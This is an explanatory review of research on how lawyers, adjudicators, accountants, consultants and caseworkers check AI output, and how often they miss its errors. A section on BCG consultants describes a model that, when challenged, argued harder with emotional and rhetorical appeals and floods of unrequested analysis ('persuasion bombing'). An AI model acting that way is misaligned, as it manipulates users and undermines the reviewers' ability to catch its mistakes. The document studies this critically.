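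The researchers advise lawyers to use AI where they can assess its reasoning, and to limit its use when they are tired or short of time. Lawyers can sometimes assess its reasoning even on unfamiliar subjects. These students knew little about the law in question, but they could assess Gemini's summary because they had a short set of sources and over an hour to work through it.

### Adjudicators and the questions they send

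Magesh, Martin and colleagues (*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, 2026) worked with Colorado's labor department to build a drafting tool and test it with working staff. Varun Magesh also led the tests of legal research tools described in the previous section. The department's adjudicators decide who qualifies for unemployment benefits. When a worker and an employer give different accounts of why the job ended, the adjudicator sends them follow-up questions. Many adjudicators keep a personal file of stock questions to paste in and adapt.

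The tool used two specially trained copies of LLaMA-3 8B, a small model from Meta that the department could run on its own secure system. The first copy suggested topics to ask about, and the adjudicator chose among them or added others. The second then drafted questions, which the adjudicator could edit, delete or add to.

Eight adjudicators worked through past claims from people who had quit their jobs, with the tool one week and without it the next. They produced 788 drafts. Six people from the department's quality assurance team and senior management then compared questionnaires for the same claim in pairs, without knowing how each was written.

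Adjudicators sent the model's draft unchanged 22% of the time and discarded it almost entirely 1% of the time. They edited it in the remaining cases, and reviewers strongly preferred the edited questionnaires to the raw drafts. However, reviewers showed no clear preference between questionnaires written with the tool and those that the same group of adjudicators wrote alone. The tool saved an average of four seconds per claim, which is indistinguishable from zero, and made questionnaires slightly longer, at 4.3 questions instead of 3.8.

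The remaining errors are harder to identify than those in the students' work, because a questionnaire is rarely just right or wrong. It can leave out an important topic or ask about something irrelevant, but the reviewers judged only which version they would rather send.

### Why the adjudicators liked the tool

All eight adjudicators called the tool very or somewhat useful. Six said they would use it regularly, and two said they would use it sometimes. Yet only half thought it saved them time, and all eight said it was important to edit the drafts.

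The adjudicators' comments suggest why they liked the tool anyway. The drafts gave them a starting point and picked out details of the claim. On simple claims, the tool helped them confirm quickly that there was little to ask. On complicated claims, editing the drafts took up the time the tool had saved. Adapting a draft may well feel easier than searching a file of stock questions, even if it takes as long. That would benefit staff, but it would not help a department that bought the tool to shorten its backlog.

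The law students' impressions were unreliable too. They thought o1-preview was better for speed and Vincent better for quality, although o1-preview had produced the larger gains in quality.

A comparison with past work would also have misled the department. In 54% of comparisons, reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts to the questionnaires that adjudicators had originally sent, and in 31% they preferred the originals. Without a control group, that would look like a good reason to adopt the tool. But reviewers favored the questionnaires that adjudicators wrote without AI during the trial over the originals by a wider margin, 56% to 26%. Magesh and colleagues offer three possible reasons: the eight adjudicators may have been more skilled than average, they weren't under pressure from a backlog, and they may have taken more care because they knew they were in a trial.

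Even if the first two reasons hold, the tool might still help in ordinary conditions, particularly when a department has to hire many inexperienced people at once. Two adjudicators said the tool often helped them find topics they would have missed. Reviewers strongly preferred the questionnaires these two wrote with it, and the pair's work without it was weaker than their colleagues'. With only two people, this result justifies another trial but not much more. It also suggests that asking staff what a tool helped them notice is more informative than asking whether they like it.

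### What a low error count leaves open

Schwarcz's two trials and the Colorado trial mainly assessed finished work, and none of them measured the share of AI errors that participants caught. As with court filings, a low error count may therefore reflect good checking or a good tool. Three hallucinations remained in the Vincent group's work, but the tool could have produced four or 60. An employer would want to know whether the checking or the tool kept errors low, because good checkers could probably cope with a worse tool and poor ones could not.

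Colorado's data come closer, since the researchers kept both the model's drafts and the final versions. They conclude from how often adjudicators edited the drafts that there is little evidence of automation bias. But nobody marked which drafts contained errors, so the 22% that went out unchanged may have needed no changes, or the adjudicators may not have read them closely.

The models in these studies (o1-preview, the 2024 version of Vincent, Gemini 2.5 Pro and LLaMA-3 8B) are also out of date. Current models probably make fewer errors in a first draft, so finished work would contain fewer errors even if people checked no better than before.

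Researchers need to know the right answers in advance to separate the person's contribution from the tool's. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) asked 66 law students to review Los Angeles debt collection cases in which the defendant had not responded, and to decide whether each case met seven legal requirements. Some students had an assistant built on OpenAI's gpt-4.1, also since superseded, which recommended an answer for each requirement and quoted the relevant passages. Research assistants had already reviewed every case three times, and the majority answer served as the answer key.

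Students with the assistant were right 5.3 percentage points more often and took about a quarter less time. They caught most of its mistakes but accepted some wrong recommendations in cases that students working alone had judged correctly. These losses were smaller than the gains from following good advice.

The assistant's benefit depended on the type of defect. In 18 of the reviews, creditors had asked the court for more than their original complaint allowed. Students caught 94% of these cases with the assistant and 61% without it. For problems with the debtor's address, the rates were 63% with the assistant and 68% without it, a difference of one case out of 19. Some of the assistant's apparent mistakes may have been mistakes in the answer key, because the research assistants agreed only moderately well on two of the requirements before the researchers added the third review.

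## Reviewers checking figures taken from company reports

The law students who reviewed debt cases had to consider seven legal requirements in each one. Many office checks are simpler and only require comparing one number with the table it came from. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 2,784 people did this with greenhouse gas figures from company reports. The researchers planted several kinds of error and measured how often people caught each kind.

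### How the experiment worked

The participants lived in the United States and did small paid tasks through the website Prolific. Each looked at ten emissions tables, one per screen. A sentence above each table gave a value "according to the AI", and the participant marked it as correct or incorrect.

Companies sort their emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers a company's own operations, such as factories and vehicles. Scope 2 covers the electricity and heat it buys, and Scope 3 covers everything else along its supply chain, such as business travel. On one sample screen, the suggested value for a company's Scope 3 emissions in 2020 was 533. The table gave 533 tonnes for 2020 and 869 for 2019, so the suggestion was right.

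The researchers wrote all the suggestions themselves. They imitated mistakes that the language model GPT-4 had made in an earlier project. In that project, described in *Addressing data gaps in sustainability reporting*, Beck, Steinberg and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to extract emissions figures from 139 reports. A short tutorial explained what counts as a valid figure, and the rules also appeared at the bottom of every screen. A valid figure covers the whole company, is an absolute amount and not a percentage, is in tonnes of carbon dioxide or the equivalent, and belongs to one of the three scopes.

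The researchers randomly assigned participants to eight groups that differed in three ways. The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong. Some participants had to type the right value whenever they flagged a wrong one, while others only had to flag it. Half of the participants also saw an offer of a £0.75 bonus, on top of their £1.95 pay, for finishing among the most accurate 10%.

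Only the last seven tables counted towards the results. Everyone saw the same seven in a random order. Four had a wrong value and three had a correct one. Participants judged about two thirds of them correctly, which is a modest score because someone who flagged all seven as wrong without looking would have been right 57% of the time.

### Copying errors and rule errors

The average hides very large differences between kinds of error. The examples below are illustrations, not the actual items.

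| Suggested value | Example | Right response | Share who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistyped digits | 553, when the table has 533 | Flag | 82% |
| Real value from the wrong year or scope | The 2019 figure, given for 2020 | Flag | about 77% |
| Real value that breaks a reporting rule | Emissions of the European factories, given as the whole company's | Flag | 31% |
| Correct value that looks wrong without specialist knowledge | One of two valid figures for the same electricity | Accept | 21% |

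Anyone can catch the first two kinds of error by finding the right row and column and comparing the numbers. About one person in five still accepted a wrong number, even though the right one was on the same screen. A figure from the wrong year was slightly harder to catch than a mistyped one, perhaps because a reviewer who searches the table for the suggested number will find it.

In the factory example, however, the number is in the table under "Scope 1", in the column for the right year. The reviewer has to notice that the row covers only part of the company and remember that this makes the figure invalid. Nearly seven in ten participants accepted the value that broke a rule, although the rules were on the screen.

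The professionals in Bishop and McDaid's spreadsheet study also had the rules in front of them, and they corrected most of the violations. But their rules dealt with familiar things like overtime pay, while the emissions rules use ideas that most people have never had to apply. Printing the rule next to the figure therefore seems to help only if reviewers can recognize a case that breaks it.

The value that only 21% handled correctly came from a report by the software company BlackBerry. To see that it was right, participants had to know that there are two ways to calculate Scope 2 emissions. The location-based method uses the average emissions of the local electricity grid, while the market-based method uses the emissions of the suppliers the company has contracts with. Suppose a company uses 1,000 megawatt-hours of electricity in a region where the grid emits 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour,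 but buys all of it from a wind farm. Its Scope 2 emissions are 400 tonnes by the first method and zero by the second. Both are valid, but a reviewer who expects a single answer could easily reject either.

Participants flagged the correct BlackBerry figure 79% of the time and the rule error 31% of the time, so their flags on these two items would have misled a manager. If they had been required to correct the BlackBerry figure, they would also have replaced it with a wrong number. Beck and colleagues concede that online workers were unlikely to have the necessary knowledge and that a different report might have been more informative.

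These percentages come from very few tables. The researchers identify two tables with notably low accuracy, BlackBerry's and the airline JetBlue's, so the 31% probably comes from JetBlue alone. A different rule error might have given a quite different figure, so 31% is not a general catch rate for rule errors. The gap between copying errors and rule errors is still large enough to take seriously.

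Roughly four in five false alarms also came from the BlackBerry table, if the four wrong values were one mistyped figure, one from the wrong year, one from the wrong scope and one rule error. In that case, the overall score implies that participants accepted the other two correct values about 90% of the time.

### When flagging an error means fixing it

Participants who had to type the right value flagged values less often than those who only had to flag. They missed more of the wrong values but raised fewer false alarms, and were slightly more accurate overall (68% compared with 66%). A gap that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

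The gap disappears in the researchers' regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant, including the time a participant spent on the task. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025), a dissertation that contains an earlier version of the study, reports that people took longer when they had to type corrections. The fastest participants were also the least accurate. Holding time constant may therefore remove some of the benefit of having to type. Because participants were assigned at random, the simple comparison is the better guide to the overall effect, and it suggests a small gain in accuracy at most.

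In the dissertation's regression, the fall in false alarms is clear, but the rise in misses could be due to chance. The regression estimates these effects for participants who were offered no bonus and saw three correct suggestions first, so it doesn't rule out a rise in misses in the other groups.

The fuller results suggest that requiring reviewers to type a correction makes them more reluctant to flag anything, so they accept more wrong values but raise fewer false alarms. The abstract of the journal version, published by Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, gives a gloomier impression. It reports that people who had to type a correction made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions, but it does not mention false alarms or overall accuracy. A manager who read only the abstract might conclude that the requirement makes reviewers worse at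 their job.

Much of the gain in accuracy may have come from the BlackBerry table, where most of the false alarms probably arose. A reviewer who doubts a correct value but has to supply a better one may look again and fail to find it. If fewer correct values had looked wrong, the same reluctance to flag values would have prevented fewer false alarms, and accuracy might not have risen at all.

Whether this trade benefits an employer depends on how common errors are and how much more harm a missed error does than a false alarm. Suppose 50 values in 1,000 are wrong, and the requirement raises the miss rate by one percentage point and lowers the false alarm rate by one point. On average, reviewers will miss 0.5 more errors and raise 9.5 fewer false alarms, so the requirement is worthwhile unless a missed error does more than 19 times as much harm as a false alarm. A wrong figure in published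 accounts could easily do that much harm.

Typing a number from a table on the same screen takes a few seconds, but an office worker who flags an error often has to trace its source, redo a calculation or write to the colleague who sent it. That gives a tired reviewer a much stronger reason to decide that a doubtful figure is probably fine. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the values and another correct the flagged ones, so that flagging creates no extra work for the first group. The second group then has to work out each problem afresh, so the arrangement makes most sense where missed errors have serious consequences.

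### Bonuses, first impressions and attitudes to AI

The bonus made no meaningful difference to accuracy, misses or false alarms. It was a weak incentive, since a participant with an average chance of winning could expect 7.5 pence from it. Beck and colleagues also suggest that people were already doing their best. Some wrote to the researchers that the task interested them, and many took longer over it than expected. More money may help a careless reviewer, but a reviewer who doesn't know the difference between two methods of counting emissions won't learn it during the task by being paid more.

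Seeing three right or three wrong suggestions at the start made no meaningful difference either. The researchers had expected early errors to make people suspicious and early successes to make them trusting. Two things could explain the apparent conflict with the think-aloud study, in which academic researchers grew less careful after small successes. Three wrong suggestions could make people suspicious only if they noticed the errors. Participants who began with three correct suggestions then met four errors in the next seven, which gave them plenty of reason to revise a good first impression. The result is therefore weak evidence about how someone would treat a tool after seeing it get 300 figures right in a row.

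Participants with less favourable views of AI were more accurate overall. They flagged more values and missed fewer errors, but raised more false alarms. This comparison covers the 1,230 participants who had answered six questions about AI and automation a week before the task, in what looked like an unrelated survey.

The regression in Beck's dissertation implies that, at typical rates, the half of survey takers who were more favourable to AI missed about seven percentage points more of the wrong values than the sceptical half. Their false alarm rate was two or three points lower, and their overall accuracy was about three points lower.

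This evidence does not justify choosing reviewers for their scepticism. More than half of the scored values were wrong, so anyone inclined to flag values had an advantage. If only 50 values in 1,000 were wrong and the same differences held, the sceptics would catch three or four more errors than the enthusiasts but raise about 25 more false alarms, making them less accurate overall. An employer might still prefer them if missing an error would have serious consequences.

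Beck and colleagues call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic factors. The table in the dissertation does not support that ranking, at least for the earlier version of the analysis. The accuracy gap between the fastest quarter of participants and everyone else was more than twice the gap between sceptics and enthusiasts, and so was one of the gaps between ethnic groups.

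The participants who had not taken the survey made up more than half of the sample, and their accuracy and miss rates resembled those of the survey takers who liked AI. This group must have included many sceptics, so something besides attitudes probably affected the results. People who return for a second task a week later may be more conscientious.

### What the time per table shows

Participants spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the rest, about a third less. They may have grown careless, or they may have learned where to look and stopped rereading the rules. Everyone also saw the same first three tables, which may have taken longer to read than the rest.

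The data can't show whether people became less accurate as they sped up, because the software did not record the order in which each person saw the last seven tables. The task also took only about nine minutes, which is too short to show what happens over a working day, let alone over months with the same tool.

The time participants spent on a table was a poor indicator of whether they judged it correctly. They spent an average of 55 seconds whether their judgement was right or wrong, and almost exactly as long on wrong values as on correct ones.

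Across participants, total time had almost no correlation with accuracy (below 0.04), but in the regression the fastest quarter were about six percentage points less accurate than the others. The other three quarters were about equally accurate. Both results can hold if rushing reduces accuracy but spending more than a moderate amount of time doesn't improve it. A few people who left the screen open while doing something else would also weaken the correlation. These results give employers a reason to recheck very fast reviews, but not to require everyone to take longer.

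### From online workers to an office

The catch rates of about 80% for copying errors are probably close to the best an office can expect from a quick check by one person. Participants had the right table in front of them and had been told to look for errors. Company reports often run to 100 pages or more, and a reviewer who has only the extracted number must first find the page. Errors are also usually rarer in practice, which makes them easier to miss.

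The figure for rule errors is harder to apply to workplaces. Accountants who specialize in emissions would presumably do much better than 31% and would recognize the BlackBerry figure. But many people who check a model's output know little more about its subject than these participants did. They may be more careful because they have a job to protect, although the participants also seem to have made an effort.

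Rule errors may also make up a larger share of errors in real extraction work. In the project that supplied the tables, Beck, Steinberg and colleagues found that 69 of the 139 reports contained no figure that met all their rules. If a model extracts a number from one of those reports, a reviewer can find it on the page and still be wrong to accept it. GPT-4 is also long out of date. If newer models copy numbers more reliably but still misapply definitions, a larger share of their errors will be the kind that most participants accepted.

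The experiment does not show how much the AI's suggestions contributed to the misses, because no group read the tables without them. People who accepted the rule error may have trusted the AI, or they may have misunderstood the table and would have picked the same number themselves. An employer would need to know which, because a warning about automation bias might help people who trusted the AI too much, but only training or a specialist would help those who misunderstood the table.

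Beck, Steinberg and colleagues used a more careful procedure to check GPT-4's figures. Two non-experts, who had attended two training meetings and done a practice round, reviewed each report independently. If they disagreed about a figure or either of them marked one as unclear, the report went to a group of four experts. The non-experts settled 83 reports and sent 56 to the experts. In 97% of cases, the experts agreed with a value that one of the non-experts had already given.

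This procedure saves much expert time, but it does not catch errors when both reviewers misunderstand a rule in the same way. If each reviewer independently missed 69% of rule errors, as the online workers did, both would miss 48%, and the experts would not see those figures unless something else in the report raised a doubt. Trained reviewers should do better, but the researchers still advise anyone unsure about the data to use only the reports that the experts reviewed.

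## Accountants and consultants reviewing work the model prepared

In the emissions project, a figure went to the experts if two reviewers disagreed about it. Some bookkeeping software identifies doubtful items itself by attaching a confidence score to each ledger entry it proposes. Choi and Xie (2025), in *Human + AI in Accounting*, studied what accountants do with such scores in everyday work. They analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and midsize firms and surveyed 277 accountants.

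### Ledger entries with a confidence score

Choi and Xie, in *Generative AI in Financial Reporting*, describe the software's main job as classifying transactions, recording accruals and reconciling accounts. Classifying a transaction means choosing the account it belongs under, such as rent or travel. An accrual records a cost in the month it relates to, even if the company pays later. Reconciling means checking that two sets of records agree, such as the ledger and the bank statement.

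A misclassified transaction usually has the right amount in the wrong account. A $1,200 payment to a computer shop might be for office supplies, which reduce this year's profit by the full amount, or for equipment, whose cost the company spreads over several years. The bank statement shows $1,200 either way, so the accountant has to find out what the company bought and know which rule applies.

According to PYMNTS's *Does Gen AI in Accounting Live up to the Hype?*, the score indicates the software's confidence in a classification. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposed entries are wrong, and 30 of those errors are among the 100 entries with the lowest scores. An accountant who catches 70% of the errors in the entries they review would find 35 by reviewing everything and 21 by reviewing only those 100, which is 60% as many for a tenth of the work. The 20 errors outside those 100 entries would go into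 the books unreviewed.

Accountants get this benefit only if they treat a low score as a reason to check the entry. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that senior accountants stepped in more when the score dropped, while junior staff were more likely to accept even entries the software had marked as uncertain. Less experienced accountants may also make too little use of the suggestions, according to a passage from the study quoted in CFO Dive. A low score is a sign that an entry may be wrong, but it doesn't show which account is right, and a junior who can't think of a better one will probably keep the one suggested.

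MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* reports the researchers' finding that accountants in general tended to follow the software's suggestions on uncertain transactions. Senior staff can step in more often than juniors and still let many doubtful entries through.

Experienced accountants also used the software for different tasks. *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), an economist's blog post that quotes the working paper at length, links one standard deviation more experience with 6% more use of AI for categorizing transactions and 3% less for accruals. That division makes sense if the software resembles the general-purpose models in a test described in Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*. In that test, a model could score 92% on classifying transactions but only 30% to 40% on writing complete journal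 entries, which need several lines with exact debits and credits. The best model tested was ChatGPT 5.4, which newer models have since overtaken.

Accountants who used AI closed their monthly books 7.5 days sooner. On average, accountants took 21.6 days after the end of the month, so the saving is about a third. The books were also more detailed, with transactions spread over 12% more accounts.

Choi and Xie treat speed and detail as signs of better reporting, but neither speed nor detail shows how many entries are wrong. A bookkeeper who uses 112 accounts instead of 100 keeps more detailed books but can still file a payment under the wrong account. The firms also chose to adopt the software, as the study's registration acknowledges, and well-run firms may be more likely both to buy new tools and to close their books early.

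A pilot experiment avoids both difficulties because the researchers assigned accountants at random and scored their accuracy. Accountants with AI categorized transactions faster and more accurately than those without it. This is the study's best evidence that AI saved time without reducing accuracy, at least for categorization, although a pilot can only support a tentative conclusion.

### Invented references in consulting reports

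A footnote in a consulting report doesn't show how likely it is to be correct, and few readers open the source. In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired Deloitte to review its system for penalizing jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited books and papers that do not exist.

Deloitte explained how this happened in a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) later released. Its team had given generative AI tools the source list and draft citations and asked them to complete the citations in the right style. It had also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case. Both tasks look clerical, which may be why they got less scrutiny than the analysis. But a model asked to complete a citation can fill a gap with an invented title that looks plausible.

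Everyone on the team had received training that stressed reviewing all outputs against source materials. According to the letter, a review corrected some errors and missed others. Six weeks later, Deloitte Australia's chief executive, Joanne Gorton, accepted in an apology that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). The two accounts could both be true if someone read through the citations without opening the sources, but neither letter describes what the reviewers did.

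The client also missed the problem, although it saw signs of it. Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) show that an official sent Deloitte a list of "formatting issues" three days before the report's date. The list included footnote links that led to a "page not found" error. A dead link looks like a typing error, and several of these addresses did contain a stray space.

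After the errors became public, the department checked the footnotes one by one. It couldn't find four of the works cited in the first 44 footnotes on its list. Deloitte had given no web address for any of the four, so testing every link would not have exposed them, but searching for each title would have.

Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, drew attention to the errors (Newsday, 2025). He recognized an invented book at once (Paoli, 2025). A journalist then sent the department a list of errors, which appears in a second set of its documents (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, 2025). The list included two books that the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford never wrote, one of them cited on five pages.

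The report also gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney and cited it to support a principle of software design, although the article argues against overly restrictive conditions on welfare. A few days later, the journalist pointed out that the report quoted a judge from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs, an error anyone could have caught by opening the order.

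The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations asked Deloitte to repay the last instalment, A$97,587 of a A$440,000 contract. Deloitte carried out a full review under its chief risk officer and maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings. That may be true, since Deloitte says the faulty AI output was confined to citations and one case summary, but readers could not use some of those citations to check the findings because they led to no source. According to the department's page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), it published the corrected report in October 2025 and replaced it in February 2026 to make further corrections. Deloitte's Canadian firm faced a similar complaint in 2025 about invented references in a health workforce plan for Newfoundland and Labrador.

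KPMG International's October 2025 report on AI agents made false claims about real organizations. The Swiss bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London all disputed its claims about their use of AI, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text and checking citations, found only 5 of the report's 45 citations accurate, according to the OECD's *KPMG AI Report Plagued by AI-Generated False Citations and Case Studies* (2026).

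Some of these errors were easy to check. KPMG wrote that NHS Greater Manchester used AI agents to predict readmissions and triage patients. A spokesperson told the Financial Times that the claim "doesn't really align" with the press release it seemed to come from, International Accounting Bulletin reports. A reviewer could have compared the claim with the press release or emailed the organization. Swiss Federal Railways called KPMG's description of its journey planning "not accurate", according to Business Today (2026). KPMG withdrew the report in June 2026 and began investigating internally how it was produced. The public record does not yet show who reviewed the draft or how.

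In these cases, outsiders found errors the firms had missed. A specialist who knew the literature happened to read the Deloitte report. GPTZero now scans consulting firms' public reports automatically, and it has a commercial reason to find errors in them. It can't scan reports that firms write for private clients.

### A contradiction between two pages

A reviewer can find some errors without opening a source by comparing one part of a document with another. *Points of Attack*, a 44-page report on fraud in loyalty schemes that EY Canada published in late 2025, is a good example. International Accounting Bulletin reports that it credited two partners and a senior manager, and that EY consultants used it to promote their cybersecurity services.

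GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* sets out the contradiction. Page 4 of the report put the value of all loyalty points worldwide at $200 billion and said that 30% to 50% of points go unused. Page 10 gave $200 billion as the value of the unused points alone. The arithmetic takes a minute:

| | All points | Unused points (30% to 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| If page 4 is right | $200 billion | $60 billion to $100 billion |
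| If page 10 is right | $400 billion to $667 billion | $200 billion |

A reader who skims the report could easily miss this, because the number is the same on both pages and so looks consistent. The descriptions of what it measures contradict each other. To find the contradiction, a reviewer can list every figure that appears more than once, write down how it is described in each place, and compare the descriptions.

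That method would have found other errors in the same report. According to page 6, attacks on loyalty schemes had risen 89% since 2019, but according to page 11, the 89% rise was from 2018 to 2019. The two pages also cited different companies for the same statistic, that 72% of loyalty programmes had reported theft or fraud. GPTZero traced the statistic to what seems to be a 2017 survey by a third company.

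If two pages give conflicting figures, a reviewer can tell that at least one is wrong, but not which one. They may both be wrong. EY gave two versions of the $200 billion figure, each with an invented source. A reviewer comparing pages would also miss a wrong figure that the report repeated consistently.

The McKinsey report that EY cited for the unused points does not exist, but a blog post from six months earlier had cited it for a very similar claim. A hurried reviewer who searched for the title and found that post might have taken it as confirmation. A reviewer has to find the McKinsey report itself, because another document that mentions it may only be repeating the mistake.

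EY Canada withdrew the report in May 2026 after GPTZero judged 16 of its 27 references to be hallucinated, according to Consulting.ca's *EY Canada takes down study after apparent AI hallucinations* (2026). Computing's *EY cybersecurity report pulled after probe finds 'AI hallucinations'* indicates that the 16 include misattributed sources as well as fabricated ones. GPTZero's total may be slightly high, because it counted at least one dead link as a hallucination while allowing that the publisher might have removed the article. Any reader with both pages could confirm the contradiction over $200 billion without relying on GPTZero's judgement.

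### Better-written wrong answers

The consulting reports show which errors got through, but not how often consultants accept a model's mistakes or how they would have done without the model. Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested this with 758 Boston Consulting Group employees in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, first released in 2023. The "frontier" is the boundary between tasks a model does well and tasks it does badly. It is "jagged" because two tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides.

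About half of the consultants developed ideas for a new shoe, a task that suited GPT-4, and those who had access to it worked faster and produced better answers. The other 373 had to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. They worked from notes on interviews with company insiders and a spreadsheet of financial data. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed how to read it. The researchers tested the task beforehand to make sure GPT-4 would get it wrong if someone just pasted in the instructions and data.

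The researchers randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short course on writing instructions for it.

| Group | Correct recommendation | Average time | Coherence score (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and short course | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

The consultants had good reasons to make an effort. The task resembled their normal work, and the best performers earned a favourable report to their supervisors. Nobody had to use the model's answer. The model's mistake was to ignore what interviewees had said about the numbers, so checking its sums against the spreadsheet would not have helped much. To find the mistake, the consultants had to read the interview notes and work through the problem themselves.

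The course may have lowered accuracy further, perhaps because it gave people confidence in the tool. But the gap between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance, since a gap that large would arise about 8% of the time if the course had no effect. The evidence that GPT-4 itself lowered accuracy is much stronger.

The coherence scores should worry a manager more. Graders who didn't know the right answer scored each recommendation on how clear, persuasive and well supported it was. GPT-4 raised the scores of both right and wrong recommendations. After adjusting for the consultants' backgrounds and earlier performance, the researchers estimate that it added 1.4 to 1.8 points to the wrong ones. Wrong recommendations averaged 5.3 without AI, so they would score around 7 with it, compared with 6 for correct recommendations written without it. A partner who approved the best-argued memo would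 often have chosen the wrong one.

The experiment shows that professionals can do worse with a model than without one on a familiar kind of problem, even when they have all the information they need. It doesn't measure how often consultants catch the model's errors, because some who had GPT-4 may have solved the problem before looking at its answer, and about 15% of those without it got the problem wrong on their own. It also covers a single task, chosen because the model failed at it, so the drop of 14 to 24 percentage points in correct answers can't be used to estimate how much harm AI does across a consultant's work.

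### Asking the model to check itself

Consultants who doubted GPT-4's answer could also question GPT-4 about it. *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, by Randazzo and colleagues, examines what happened when they did. The study covered 244 Boston Consulting Group consultants, according to Stackpole's *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (2026). They were probably the same people as the two GPT-4 groups in the brand task, which also total 244.

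MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes how the model tended to argue harder for an analysis when users challenged it, instead of reconsidering. It appealed to their logic, trust and emotions, and produced large amounts of data and analysis that nobody had asked for. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". The extra material gives the reviewer more to check, and a consultant short of time may accept the answer because the argument for it is so long.

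This can happen without any intent to deceive. A language model bases its reply to a challenge on the conversation so far, including its own first answer. If that answer ignored the interview notes, asking "are you sure?" adds no information about them. The reply draws on the same training and the same material, so whatever caused the first mistake can easily cause another.

A model's confirmation is useful only to the extent that the model confirms right answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the model, when challenged, confirms 95% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. It will confirm about 943 answers, 40 of them wrong. The error rate among the confirmed answers is 4.2%, only slightly below the original 5%. The human reviewer in the earlier example reduced the error rate to 1.7%. A model that changed its answer whenever anyone objected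 would be no more useful, because it would change right answers as readily as wrong ones.

Asking a different model gives a more independent check, though not a fully independent one. GPTZero found that ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity all repeated false information from the EY report when asked about loyalty fraud. A reviewer who checked EY's claims with any of them could have mistaken EY's errors for confirmation.

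The study shows that questioning the model that wrote an answer is an unreliable way to review it. Consultants could also check the answer against the interview notes. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, went further than this evidence in telling MIT Sloan that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised", meaning the practice of relying on a person to review what AI produces.

Both Boston Consulting Group studies appear to rest on the April 2023 version of GPT-4. The journal version of the frontier study adds new graders for the shoe task, but they scored the same consultants' 2023 work. Current models might well solve the brand problem, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues expect tasks to move inside the frontier as models improve. The finding about persuasion is probably more dated, because it describes how one model replied to challenges, and developers can change that through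 training. The finding about the consultants depends more on how people behave when a model gives them a fluent wrong answer, though a better model would give fewer such answers.

A reviewer can still question the model, as long as the answer points to something they can check outside the conversation. A consultant could ask which interview is relevant to the recommendation, then read that interview in full, including the parts the model left out.

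## Caseworkers given right and wrong answers about food benefits

Dell'Acqua and colleagues chose their brand task because GPT-4 got it wrong. At work, a tool is usually right about most questions and wrong about some, and nobody tells staff which are which. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) recreated that situation with 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits and varied how often the tool was right.

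The caseworkers help people apply for public benefits and had about four years of experience on average. The questions were about the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, or food stamps), which helps low-income Americans buy food. Whether someone qualifies, and for how much, can depend on their income, age, disability, household members and student status.

### How the experiment set the chatbot's accuracy

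The researchers used national audit data to find the SNAP rules that agencies most often get wrong. GPT-4 drafted multiple-choice questions about those rules, and SNAP specialists revised them and confirmed the answers. One example question used to guide the drafting was whether a full-time college student with a 3-year-old child can count as part of the household. She can, because caring for a child under 6 exempts her from the student rule. One wrong option, that full-time students are automatically ineligible, sounds reasonable to someone who has forgotten the exemption.

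Each caseworker answered 45 questions about hypothetical clients. A control group of 31 had no help. The other 94 saw a suggested answer with each question. The suggestions came from GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, and the text appeared gradually, like a chatbot's reply. For each question, the team and its specialists chose the most helpful correct suggestion and, where the models had produced a suitable one, the most plausible wrong one. This let them control how many of a caseworker's 45 suggestions were wrong, from none to 21, which set the chatbot's accuracy between 53% and 100%.

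This experiment is still useful although GPT-4o is out of date, because it shows what happens when a chatbot is right 60%, 80% or 98% of the time. An employer can look up the result for the accuracy closest to its current tool's. This works only if newer models' mistakes are about as easy to spot as GPT-4o's. If the newer mistakes are rarer but subtler, caseworkers will catch a smaller share of them.

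| Suggestions | Average accuracy of the suggestions | Caseworkers | Caseworkers' correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31 | 49% |
| Poor (53% to 73% right) | 63% | 26 | 57% |
| Medium (80% to 93% right) | 87% | 17 | 73% |
| Good (96% to 100% right) | 98% | 51 | 76% |

Even poor suggestions helped a little. But in every group, the caseworkers scored lower than the chatbot would have scored alone.

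### What a wrong suggestion did

For 35 of the questions, some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, some saw a right one and the control group saw none. The table gives the share of correct answers in each case.

| Questions | Wrong suggestion | No suggestion | Right suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 30% | 75% | 85% |
| Medium (11) | 22% | 54% | 79% |
| Hard (20) | 13% | 22% | 68% |
| All 35 | 19% | 38% | 73% |

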